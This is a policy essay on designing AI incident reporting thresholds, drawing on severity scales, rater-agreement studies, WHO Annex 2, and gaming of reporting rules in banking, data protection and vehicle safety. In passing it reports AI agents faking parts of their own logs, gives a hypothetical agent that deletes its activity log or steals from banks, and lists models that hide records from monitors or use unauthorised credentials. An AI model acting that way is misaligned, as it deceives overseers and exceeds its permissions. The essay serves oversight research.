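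Tolerances, like other triggers, can be uniform or scaled to harm. Scaling them to harm would make a small rise in suicidal thinking worth a report, while emotional reliance on a chatbot might need a larger rise.

No AI regime can yet run such a system, because there is no baseline. Gomez and colleagues set out three steps. First, companies and regulators have to agree on what they are measuring, since OpenAI counts users per week, Anthropic counts conversations, and the two use different categories. Companies then have to measure continuously, instead of publishing occasional research as they have so far. Only then can anyone set a tolerance. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado add that even imperfect working definitions would give everyone something to test and refine.

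Until then, each company in effect chooses its own normal. A baseline drawn from today's figures would also treat today's harm as acceptable, which nobody has decided. An authority could avoid that by asking companies to report the level itself once a year, along with how they measured it, and to report promptly whenever it moves outside its tolerance. A company that changes the software that detects such conversations would need to run the old and new versions side by side, or the extra conversations found by a better detector would look like a rise in mental health crises.

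### Harms that no scale describes

Weighting a trigger by severity helps only if the scale captures the harm. MIT's level 4 mainly describes tangible outcomes, so the case of the chatbot users, like the sexual deepfakes discussed earlier, scored 3 in several categories and 4 in none.

The study gives two accounts of why the Grok case escalated anyway. In one, the severity question triggered escalation once the images were added up. In the other, no category reached level 4, and the case escalated because regulators in 12 jurisdictions had opened investigations. The second account implies that the severity question was, in the words of Gomez and colleagues, "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm. On that account, a state or national rule that used the same scale without a question about borders would have missed both cases.

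The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that recorded incidents with moderate or high scores in several harm categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. A simple way to catch these incidents would be to treat scores of 3 in three categories as a 4. This would also raise some trivial cases to a 4, so a rule-maker should test the change on past incidents before adopting it.

The scale also doesn't account for who was hurt. The research group AI Forensics found that nearly 10% of the Grok content it recovered showed minors in sexual activities, but those images scored the same as images of adults. Many countries' laws treat sexual images of children as a separate and more serious crime, regardless of the number of images. Gomez and colleagues want the severity rating to rise when victims belong to a vulnerable group, and they note that OpenAI already estimates users' ages and flags signs of mental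 illness for its own safeguards. Putting sexual images of children on an always-report list would be simpler than adjusting a score, and it would not depend on how accurately a company estimated anyone's age.

A uniform threshold of 50 casualties also misses all of this. But a weighted trigger can mislead in a way that a uniform one doesn't, because it appears to account for each kind of harm. If the scale has no terms for psychological harm, the rule will treat that harm as minor, and the people applying the rule may think someone judged it to be minor when the scale only omits it.

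### How far to trust the test

Gomez and colleagues designed the framework, chose the incidents and scored them. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently and recommend repeating the exercise with companies, officials and members of the public. Ten incidents are also too few to estimate how often anything goes wrong. They chose the ten to cover many types of risk, including awkward cases, so the five escalations can't be used to estimate what share of real incidents deserve escalation.

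The framework is also meant to determine when governments should mobilise together, unlike an ordinary reporting rule. It may rightly exclude an incident that one country can handle alone, even if that incident still deserves a report at home. The findings about confirmed harm, single incidents and standing conditions also apply to ordinary reporting rules, because the AI Act and SB 53 share those designs, but the specific cut-offs, such as level 4, don't carry over.

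A larger gap is that all ten cases were notable enough to attract attention. Such a sample can expose serious events that a trigger misses, but it can't show how many minor ones it catches. A rule-maker needs both figures and could get them from a random batch of entries like Atherton's. Several people would mark the entries they would want to hear about before seeing the draft rule, and someone else would then apply the rule. Marked entries that the rule leaves out are misses, and unmarked entries that it selects are false alarms.

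The batch should also include events that became public only because a company or an outside researcher disclosed them, such as the hijacked German wiki and the visa forms, since a press-based record will hold few of these. If every mandatory report stated the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data about the system, and who was affected, as CSET proposes, an authority could rerun the test each year on its own reports.

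## Checking that different people would classify the same event alike

Applying a draft rule to past incidents works only if the people who apply it read it the same way. Suppose a chatbot company's duty officer finds an alarming conversation and must decide whether to report it. A year later, a regulator reviews the same file and decides whether the company should have reported it. The trigger is legible if both reach the same answer. If the wording allows two answers, a company can be fined for an honest misreading, and a careless company has an excuse for not reporting.

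### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules, which settle what the law requires before anyone acts, from standards, which leave a court or regulator to settle it afterwards. "More than 50 people" is a rule and "serious harm" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules take more effort to write because someone has to work out the answer in advance, while standards take more effort to apply because everyone who must obey or enforce them has to work it out again.

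The choice therefore depends largely on how often the same kind of case comes up. Suppose a regulator spends $500,000 on research and consultation to define discrimination by hiring software precisely, and the definition saves $2,500 of legal work in each case. The savings would cover the expense after 200 cases, which would take 100 years if there were two cases a year.

This argument is weaker for the gravest events. Thefts of model weights are rare, but every developer has to decide in advance how it would respond to one, so 15 developers pay lawyers to interpret a vague clause even if no theft ever happens. A duty officer who misreads the clause may also leave a theft unreported, and the resulting harm could far exceed the legal fees. A few precise rules for grave events are therefore worth writing even if companies almost never use them.

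### Four diseases and four questions

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses a rule for some events and a standard for the rest. Annex 2 of its International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, determines which outbreaks and other health events a country must report. It is probably the best-tested weighted trigger in any field.

In the version that researchers have tested, a country must report every case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza. For anything else, officials answer four questions:

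1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Two yes answers make the event reportable. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, officials report a listed disease within 24 hours of confirming it. For any other event, they first judge with disease experts whether to report it.

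Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested whether countries decide in the same way which events to report to WHO. They sent short descriptions of ten fictitious events to the 193 national offices that report to WHO, and 142 answered between November 2009 and January 2010. Seven public health experts judged the same events, and an answer counted as correct if at least five of them gave it.

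The experts considered five of the events reportable, and a median of 82% of the offices agreed. For the four events that the experts would not have reported, median agreement was 51%. The experts could not agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals, which 78% of the offices would have reported.

Agreement was high where common sense settled the matter, as with drinking water contaminated with arsenic. It was low for a moderate rise in dengue cases, because Annex 2 does not say how big a rise is serious. The question about international spread caused the most trouble, because offices could reasonably disagree about whether spread must be imminent or only possible.

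Offices did not apply even the precise rules consistently. One of the ten events was a case of wild polio, which is always reportable, yet no event got more than 91% agreement. The survey form made offices answer the four questions for polio too, which may have confused some. And 64% of the offices broke the two-yes rule at least once, either by not reporting after two yeses or by reporting without them.

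A second study is closer to the situation of a duty officer and a regulator. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) had one investigator apply Annex 2 to 175 real events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged each event with hindsight and considered 46 to be of international concern. The investigator would have reported 44 of those, but also 80 of the other 129, so nearly two-thirds of the reports would have been false alarms.

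| Question | How often the investigator and the experts agreed |
|---|---|
| Serious impact | 50% |
| Unusual or unexpected | 58% |
| International spread | 81% |
| Travel or trade restrictions | 96% |

Anyone can check later whether a disease crossed a border or a country closed its market, but "serious" and "unusual" are matters of opinion. The spread criterion did better here than in the survey, probably because a single investigator interpreted it the same way throughout, while the 142 offices each had their own interpretation.

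Both studies conclude that the false alarms are tolerable while countries send few reports. An AI authority could likewise tolerate false alarms in reports of rare, grave events, but not in complaints about hiring software. Both studies also recommend more specific criteria, which the officials would welcome. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey from the same months in which half of the 133 offices that replied wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases and two-thirds wanted more worked cases. Yet 88% rated their own knowledge of Annex 2 as good or excellent, so people's confidence in a rule is poor evidence that they apply it alike.

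### Three phrases in AI law

AI law relies heavily on words like "serious". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident is too vague to build a reporting process on.

The Commission's draft test for "serious harm to a person's health" is a hospital admission, which is clear to anyone who has the medical file. The duty officer has only a chat transcript, while the regulator may have the file a year later, so they may classify the same event differently even though both understand the rule. The result also depends on local practice. A user in a psychotic episode may go to hospital in one country but stay at home with family in another, where beds are scarce.

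The draft's "large scale" test for infringements of fundamental rights leaves more room for disagreement, because one reader may count people and another may look at the share of people affected. In 2025, a weapons detector at a Baltimore-area high school mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as a loss of rights and freedoms, not physical harm, because the student was not injured. Under the Commission's draft, a reader could take the scale to be one student, which makes the case unreportable, or every student the system scans, which may make it reportable.

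California's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" doesn't specify a baseline, as the dispute over the July breach showed, or whose estimate counts. Two engineers could agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether the developer must report it. The Office of Emergency Services could publish guidance modeled on Annex 2, with questions about things a developer can observe, such as whether the model altered or hid records that its monitors rely on, used a credential nobody gave it, or reached a system outside the test. Two yes answers would count as a material increase. Judging by Annex 2, this would produce some false alarms, but the law covers few developers and the events are rare.

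### How well people agree about AI incidents

Researchers have measured agreement on how to classify AI incidents several times, usually with a score such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, whose alpha is a similar score, recommends at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones.

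Two experts who graded ten incidents in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot agreed poorly on severity, with a weighted kappa of 0.31, compared with 0.56 on the AI Act's risk levels. The language models that did as well as the experts on severity therefore met a low standard.

Agreement is better on what kind of harm occurred. Two members of Jiao and colleagues' team independently coded 150 incidents involving children, with an alpha of 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for what had gone wrong. Kappa was 0.58 for whether an incident carried a plausible risk of much worse harm, which is the judgement a near-miss rule requires. The coders also found it hard to separate improper use from malicious use. The Commission's draft requires a similar distinction between unexpected user errors and misuse that the provider could have foreseen.

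People may agree on which harms are worse but still rate them differently. The four annotators in *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models harm disabled people, ranked the categories of harm almost identically, but their typical ratings ranged from 2 to 4, and their alpha on severity was between 0.43 and 0.56. They differed mainly in where they placed the numbers, so agreed examples for each level ("a 4 is at least as bad as this") should help with that kind of disagreement.

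Examples will help less where people disagree on principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses to people with mental health problems. Only about 19% of the variation in their severity ratings reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest was disagreement and noise. The experts disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes, and did so consistently, because they followed different clinical approaches. A rule-maker has to choose between such approaches, because defining "severe" more clearly without choosing would only hide the choice.

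Narrower questions produce more agreement than a severity scale, though not always by much. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) had people judge whether incidents fitted questions that specify who is at risk, what exposes them and which harm to count. The average kappa was 0.56 for injuries from self-driving cars and 0.68 for chatbots. On chatbots, the raters agreed well about whether the harm had occurred (0.87) but much less about whether the specified group was at risk (0.51), so the part of the question that defines the group needs rewriting.

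Revising the rules after a trial can produce strong agreement. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two raters tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of 156 service failures, discussed their differences and refined the rules. A later check gave a kappa of 0.89. However, they were classifying failures by technical cause, which is easier to determine than severity. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that better definitions and examples reduced, but did not eliminate, differences in how people classified harm.

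### Ten written cases

A rule-maker can test a draft in an afternoon with a smaller version of the design used by Haustein and colleagues. The rule-maker writes ten short cases, most of them close to a reporting threshold, using only the facts someone would have in the first hours. Five people then classify the cases without talking to each other. They should include someone like the real duty officer and someone from the authority, not just lawyers who helped to write the rule. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people labelled AI security incidents, and they differed most on harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third.

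Suppose a draft rule requires reports of stolen model weights, serious harm to someone's health, large-scale infringement of rights, and model deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The cases and votes below are invented.

| Case | Votes to report, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights | 5 |
| A patient dies after triage software marks the case as not urgent | 5 |
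| A hiring tool rejects everyone over 60 at 200 employers | 5 |
| A chatbot user spends a night in hospital after mixing medicines | 4 |
| A hiring tool wrongly rejects 30 applicants from one ethnic group | 3 |
| A fraud detector wrongly stops 12 of a village's 15 disability payments | 3 |
| An agent deletes part of its own activity log, and nobody knows why | 2 |
| A self-driving shuttle brakes hard and a passenger bruises a knee | 0 |
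| A chatbot misquotes a shop's refund terms to 40 customers | 0 |
| An image tool draws an unflattering picture of a mayor | 0 |

The agreement score, Fleiss' kappa, corrects for agreement by chance. The five people form ten pairs per case, and across all ten cases 78% of the pairs gave the same answer. Since 27 of the 50 votes were to report, two people voting at random at that rate would agree 0.54² + 0.46², or about 50%, of the time. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could be, (0.78 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), which gives 0.56 and is too low for a rule that carries fines.

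The cases people disagreed on are more useful than the score. Two of the three that divided people most depend on "large scale", because some people counted victims and others looked at the share affected. The rule-maker could define it as at least 20 people, or at least a quarter of those the system assessed in one place. If everyone then voted to report both cases, the score would rise to 0.79. The deleted log case would still divide people, and "materially increased" would be the next term to rewrite.

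Classifiers should answer each part of the rule separately and also give a final answer. Haustein and colleagues could identify the problem with the question about spread, and the offices that broke the two-yes rule, only because they had asked for both kinds of answer. Under a weighted rule, classifiers should also choose a deadline, since two people who agree that an event is reportable may still choose different deadlines.

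Ten cases give only a rough score. If two people had changed their minds about the 30 applicants, the score would have been 0.67 instead of 0.56. Easy cases would also produce a high score without showing whether people agree on hard ones. A new wording will look better than it is if the rule-maker tests it on the cases that inspired it, so the second round needs new cases and preferably new people. The MIT AI Risk Initiative had this problem when it tested eight language models on assigning AI Act risk levels. Four did worse than chance. Clearer instructions brought the best model up to the experts' level, but the Initiative tested those instructions on the same ten incidents. It plans to hold some incidents back for the next test.

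Language models make it easy to test a draft trigger on hundreds of past incidents and find those where a small change in wording changes the classification. But running one model five times does not replace asking five people, because every run shares the same tendencies in interpreting text.

Once a year, the authority could send one of the cases to companies unannounced, as a drill. WHO's office for the Western Pacific has run such exercises since 2008. *Exercise Crystal* (Goddard, Khut and Samaan, 2025) reports that on average 80% of participating countries notified the simulated event. The office could reach 99% by email but only 64% by telephone, which would matter if a real event happened at night.

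### Clear about the wrong thing

Critics of numerical thresholds can fairly object that people may agree perfectly on a bad rule. If the draft rule required more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, all five people would vote against reporting all ten cases, including the stolen weights. Agreement would be complete, and the authority would learn nothing. (Kappa would have no value at all, because chance agreement would be 100% too.)

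The ten-case check therefore also needs answers from people who mark the cases worth reporting without having seen the draft, as in the test on past incidents. Comparing the two sets of answers shows whether the rule is wrong or only unclear. Haustein and colleagues compared the offices' answers with each other and with those of experts. On foot-and-mouth disease, the offices largely agreed with each other while the experts were divided, so the two comparisons can give different results.

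A clear threshold set at the wrong level is also easier to correct. Nobody disputes that the July breach of Hugging Face fell far short of 50 casualties, so critics of California's figure can argue about whether it should be lower or should not apply to such events. People still disagree about what the deception category covers, so a legislature can't easily fix it.

A rule can also be precise without relying on a single number. Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as separate from whether its content is fixed in advance, so a rule-maker can set several thresholds. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules on computer failures at banks, whose thresholds include 10% of users or 100,000 clients, 24 hours, two member states and €100,000. They also describe a breach that harms 10,000 users but meets neither of California's figures. At a firm with 90,000 users, that breach would exceed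 the EU's 10% threshold.

A list of numerical thresholds can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of yet, which is why Haustein and colleagues consider the broad wording of Annex 2 a major strength. An AI rule could keep one open clause for new kinds of events, though the rule-maker should expect people to disagree about it. According to *IHR brief 2*, a guide to the Regulations, a country that is unsure or lacks information can consult WHO in confidence without making a formal report. An AI authority could offer duty officers the same option and promise not to fine a company for misreading the open clause if it had called to ask.

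## How companies avoid or overuse a trigger, and what limits it

Even when a duty officer reads the trigger correctly, the company may prefer not to report, or may report everything for fear of a fine. AI reporting is too new for anyone to know how often either happens, but banks, carmakers and companies that hold personal data have had reporting duties for longer, and their record shows which tactics to expect.

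### Just under $10,000

US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000. Money launderers avoid these reports by splitting large deposits into smaller ones, a practice called smurfing or structuring. Takáts (2006), in an early version of *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, points out that the rule still helps, because splitting makes laundering more cumbersome. US law also makes it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report, even if the money is clean.

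In 1996 the US added the suspicious activity report, which relies on the bank's judgement. A run of $9,500 deposits can trigger one. Regulators left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not plan around it, but this also leaves banks unsure what it covers.

This combination would work less well for AI. In banking, the customer splits the deposits, and the bank, which usually has no part in the scheme, watches for it. An AI developer both controls the quantity that triggers a report and files the report. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer can stay below the threshold by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25, with no intermediary like a bank to flag it.

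An authority could ask for a one-line notice of every training run above half the threshold and look for a cluster just below it. If ten runs ended between 9 and 10 × 10^25 and none between 10 and 11, the threshold would probably be influencing how developers train. The notices would take little effort, but they would extend reporting to developers that lawmakers meant to exempt. The authority also couldn't tell from a cluster which developers stopped early to avoid the law and which ran out of budget.

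### One theft or 300

A company can also divide an incident into smaller ones after it has happened. California's $1 billion damage threshold applies to a single incident. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent steals $4 million from each of 300 banks. The thefts total $1.2 billion, which passes the threshold only if they count as one incident.

The countermeasure is to count events with the same fault together, but this creates disputes about which events share a fault. An authority can avoid some of these disputes by adding up the events itself, if every report has to list the other recent events involving the same model. That doesn't help if all 300 thefts fall below the threshold and nobody files a report, so the authority also needs a periodic count of the events that companies did not report.

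### When the company "knew"

Reporting deadlines in the EU and California run from when the company learns of an incident, so a company gains time by keeping a case "under investigation". Delay can also be innocent. In the first year of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), 13% of breach notifications to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) missed the deadline, which is normally 72 hours (DPC, 2019). At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 2026 outage did not know what a team had seen in May.

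The strictest rule on notice comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has notice of a crash as soon as it receives information about it from any source, inside or outside the company. Media reports, customer complaints and lawsuits all count, even if unverified. The company then has five days to report the worst crashes. If it doesn't have all the facts by then, it must send what it has and update the report later.

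With a similar definition, an AI company could not argue that its managers were unaware of what its engineers knew. But the company would have to report allegations that turn out to be false. That is tolerable for crashes, which leave damaged cars and police records, and the definition would also work for unauthorised access to an outside system, which leaves traces. It would work badly for claims that a chatbot caused a mental breakdown, because a company with hundreds of millions of users would forward complaints that neither it nor the authority could check.

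An authority needs a company's records to find out when the company knew. A rule could require developers to preserve internal alerts and logs of what their agents did, in storage that neither staff nor agents can edit. Agents are included because METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own logs. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, since a chatbot's logs contain users' conversations and a large store of them would attract thieves. Developers could keep the alerts and agent logs for years and delete ordinary conversations much sooner.

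### Thirty seconds before the crash

If a rule counted only crashes in which the automated system was on at the moment of impact, a company would not have to report a crash if its system had handed control back to the driver one second earlier. NHTSA's order therefore counts any system that was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. It also counts failed attempts to switch the system on. The drawback is that some reports concern crashes in which the system played no part, such as when a driver turned it off 25 seconds earlier and then ran a red light.

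AI agents need a similar rule, because an agent may stop, or ask a human to approve the last step, just before the damage occurs. The right window depends on the domain. Thirty seconds is enough for a car, but a patient who follows bad advice about medicines may fall ill a week later.

NHTSA narrowed the order, effective 16 June 2025, to reduce what it called unnecessary burdens. Companies must still report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an air bag deploys. A tow-away alone now triggers this report only for automated driving systems, not for driver-assistance systems, which need the driver's constant attention. Companies report minor crashes of automated vehicles once a month, and the order now sets a $1,000 damage threshold for these reports, with exceptions such as crashes that involved no other vehicle.

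A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 would therefore not show that the cars had become safer. Anyone comparing the two periods would first have to remove the older crashes that the new criteria exclude. The $1,000 threshold also depends on the damage that a company "reasonably" expects, so a company could avoid reporting a crash by estimating the damage too low.

The order makes manufacturers and operators each responsible for reporting, although one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. A company takes a greater risk by staying silent when somebody else may report the same crash. An AI rule could get the same benefit by requiring reports from the model's developer, the company running the app and the cloud provider. It could also accept reports from victims and researchers, since outsiders exposed the Hugging Face breach and the hijacked German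 wiki. The drawback is double counting. NHTSA warns that the totals in some of its charts exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies report the same crash with different details.

### Tests that nobody runs

A developer can avoid reporting that a model has crossed a capability threshold by never testing the model, testing a weak version, or stopping the tests when the results start to look bad. Since companies judge for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold, outsiders may never find out.

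A rule can require tests on fixed dates and treat an untested model as having crossed the threshold. This puts the burden on the company that skipped the test, but it also makes companies pay to test obviously harmless models. A developer could still run a poor test on time, so an authority needs to conduct random audits, picking a few models or closed incident files without warning and having someone else repeat the assessment.

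The best evidence for audits comes from Italian banks. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, particularly when the authority followed up with an intervention. The increase was not limited to the low-quality reports that critics of strict enforcement had feared.

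AI audits would be harder because the auditors would need access to unreleased models, strong security and skills that few governments have. But there are few developers to cover. With 15 developers, three audits a year would reach each one every five years on average, and no developer could rule out being audited next.

### Arguing the severity down

With a weighted trigger, a company can try to avoid a report by disputing the harm grade instead of the number. Under the GDPR, for example, a company must notify the regulator of a personal data breach unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people, and the company makes that assessment.

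The result is a lot of reports. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey 2026* (2026) found an average of 443 a day in the year to 27 January 2026, up 22% from 363 the year before. That is about 162,000 a year. At least some reports are defensive. The EDPS, which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, says one difficulty is that it receives notifications of breaches the sender had judged to pose no risk.

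Companies in different countries also seem to apply the same rule very differently. Between May 2018 and January 2025, organisations in the Netherlands sent 171,140 notifications and those in Italy sent 11,096. Italy has more than three times as many people, so the Dutch sent about 50 times as many per person. Differences in security can hardly explain such a gap, so the Dutch are probably over-reporting, the Italians under-reporting, or both.

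In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a higher bar for reporting data breaches. Companies would have to notify the regulator only of a breach "likely to result in a high risk", and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so (LexBlog, 2025). The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, backed both changes in *Digital Omnibus*, arguing that they would cut paperwork significantly without weakening people's protection. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that national governments agreed their position in October 2026 and that talks can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own. No obligation had changed as of early November, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), so the lower bar still applies.

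The proposal would reduce the number of minor reports, but it would also make it easier for companies to understate severity. Currently, a company must report a breach it grades as medium, and the regulator can disagree with the grade. Under the higher threshold, the regulator would not see that breach and so could not challenge the grade.

An authority can limit under-reporting by requiring a short, dated assessment of every event that a company decides not to report, and checking a random sample. Suppose companies hold 10,000 such assessments, and the authority reads 200 and finds ten events that should have been reported. Then companies probably failed to report about 500 events in total, with a likely range of 250 to 900. The assessments bring back some of the paperwork that the higher threshold was meant to remove, although an internal note is shorter than a notification.

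The authority can also set the grade for some kinds of incident in advance, instead of leaving it to the company. The Commission's proposal includes a common list of circumstances in which a breach is likely to be high-risk. An AI authority could similarly rule that any incident involving a child counts as severe. The list has to stay short, or the authority will again receive too many reports.

### How higher fines can make reports less useful

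The published version of *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models defensive reporting with a bank that watches transactions and a government that decides which ones to investigate. The government fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but never for reporting an innocent one. The bank is never certain whether a transaction is money laundering, and its reports can't convey how suspicious it is. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports everything, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing.

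Here is the same logic with invented figures for an AI company. It records 1,000 unusual events a year, ten of them real dangers. Its monitoring software flags nine of the ten, along with 99 harmless events. A report costs the company $10,000. If the company doesn't report a real danger, the authority finds out one time in five and fines it.

| Fine for a missed danger | What the company reports | Reports | Real dangers among them |
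|---|---|---|---|
| Below $600,000 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| $600,000 to $44.6 million | Flagged events | 108 | 9 (8%) |
| Above $44.6 million | Everything | 1,000 | 10 (1%) |

One flagged event in 12 is a real danger, so a company that doesn't report a flagged event has a 1 in 60 chance of being fined. For an unflagged event, the chance is 1 in 4,460. If the fine is above $44.6 million, even that small chance costs the company more on average than the paperwork, so it is better off reporting every event. The authority then learns of one more real danger, but it can no longer tell the 108 flagged events from the rest.

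Takáts concludes that fines should fall as the possible harm rises. The government investigates more where the harm is greater, so the same fine already puts more pressure on the bank to report. If the authority in the example finds two in five missed dangers, the company starts reporting everything once the fine reaches $22.3 million. A $30 million fine that used to work would now be too high. A lawmaker who lowers the reporting threshold for weapons help and attaches the largest fines to it may therefore get the least informative reports in the domain that matters most.

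The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a report can't convey the level of suspicion. If the form requires the company to state how likely the danger is and why, the authority can sort the 1,000 reports and may even want all of them. The 892 extra reports cost the company $8.9 million, which is worth spending for one more real warning if acting on it would avert $1 billion of harm. Extra reports do the most damage where the stakes are modest and the authority can read only a few reports.

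Takáts also suggests charging for reports. With a fine of $60 million, staying silent about an unflagged event costs a company about $13,500 on average, so it files a report. Adding a $4,000 fee would make filing more expensive than staying silent, while staying silent about a flagged event would still cost $1 million. But a fee would also discourage the voluntary near-miss reports that a learning system needs, so those should be free.

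The evidence for the model is suggestive. US fines rose in the decade before 2006 and included a $50 million penalty against AmSouth Bank for failing to file reports. Banks filed more reports, prosecutions for money laundering fell, and regulators complained of "defensive filing". Prosecutions may have fallen for other reasons, such as the shift of attention to terrorism after 2001. The Italian results suggest the opposite, perhaps because an inspector can see whether a bank's judgement is sound, while a fine for a missed report punishes only the failure to file.

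### Fining concealment separately

A fine that deters deliberate hiding may be large enough to make honest companies report everything. Suppose hiding an incident saves a company $5 million by avoiding a launch delay, and the authority discovers one hidden incident in 20. The fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter hiding, more than twice the level at which the company in the table starts reporting everything. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would cost the company $50,000 on average, which is unlikely to change its decision.

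The law therefore needs a modest fine for misjudging an event in good faith and a very large one for deleting logs, falsifying dates or telling staff not to run a test. But proving intent is slow and expensive, and companies may respond by putting less in writing. A daily fine doesn't require proof of intent. NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the maximum daily rate, a company could owe about $195,000 for a report filed a week late and about $10 million for one hidden for a year.

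Authorities often rely on employees to reveal hidden incidents. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, California law protects any employee from retaliation for telling the authorities that a developer failed to report a critical safety incident, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their boards every quarter on what staff disclose.

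The protection doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, though an employee can also sue for damages. The protection also depends on the trigger, because an employee who sees a dangerous near miss can't cite a failure to report it if the law didn't require a report. Staff who work on critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic risk itself, but LawAI notes that a danger to 49 people doesn't appear to qualify as one.

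Wider protection would bring in some mistaken or malicious complaints, which take time to check. A company can reduce the mistaken ones by telling its staff which incidents it has already reported.

### Whether a duty to report silences volunteers

Some critics argue that mandatory reporting rules leave authorities with less information. After the Hugging Face breach, Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school warned that such rules could unintentionally discourage voluntary reporting. In the worst case he described, companies hide vulnerabilities because they fear that a report will "automatically trigger punitive actions or unwarranted shutdowns" (quoted in Buie-Moltz, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*).

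Data breach notifications offer some evidence that fear of the consequences discourages reporting. In its *GDPR fines and data breach survey January 2025* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper attributed several years of nearly flat notifications to companies' growing wariness of the investigations, fines and compensation claims that can follow. But notifications rose 22% the following year, while those risks remained. Companies seem to have worried about the consequences of a report, which an authority can change without dropping the duty to report.

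Voluntary disclosures, which a reporting duty might discourage, have also come late. OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face breach and the wiki incident only after others had made them public. Chris Parker, a colleague of Laseter's, suggests learning from product recalls, where companies often know about defects that nobody else can see. Recall systems need incentives to disclose a defect and credible consequences for failing to act on it.

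An AI law could encourage companies to report on time by barring the authority from using a timely report as evidence against the company that filed it. A reckless company might then report quickly to protect itself, so the protection should cover only the report. The authority could still punish the recklessness using logs, audits and witnesses.

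## Assembling a trigger with several levels

Legal protection may encourage a company to report, but the company still needs a rule that tells it what to report and how fast. A rule-maker can write one in seven steps, each of which relies on the steps before it:

1. State what the reports are for.
2. Write a short always-report list.
3. Set measurable criteria for other events that deserve their own report.
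4. Add a rule for counting related small events together.
5. Require periodic summaries of what falls below the criteria.
6. Scale deadlines and detail to the harm.
7. Decide who may change the numbers, and when.

For example, a hypothetical developer runs a chatbot with 100 million users and sells access to its model to 2,000 other companies. Its regulator follows the seven steps.

### Purpose, and where the current proposals disagree

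The regulator mainly wants early warning of grave dangers, and after that to learn about common faults. It leaves punishment and compensation mostly to the courts. Companies must therefore report some events before anyone is hurt, and the regulator needs at least a rough count of minor events.

Three current proposals would help it to different degrees. GovAI's brief, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026, makes seven recommendations. Two of them widen the trigger, to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. The other five cover what surrounds a report:

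- independent investigations of serious cases
- more reliable attribution of what agents do
- rules on which data developers must keep
- pilots of safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly
- follow-up to make sure that developers fix the failure and share the lessons

Arnold and Llerena would lower the reporting threshold and keep most reports short. They would have companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and safety failures. Wei and Heim use nine industries to show which designs have worked elsewhere, but they don't propose a single design.

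| | GovAI | Arnold and Llerena | Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Mandatory | Mandatory if the event reveals a danger or a safety failure | Usually voluntary in other industries, though a mandate is possible |
| Duty to report | Wider than now | Wide, with light reports | Mandatory for severe harm, with voluntary channels for the rest |
| Protection | Pilot safe harbours | Confidentiality, with pooled and anonymous reports | Limited liability protection, mostly for voluntary reports |
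| Speed | Early | Fast for a few severe events, slower for most | A short report soon after discovery, with details later |

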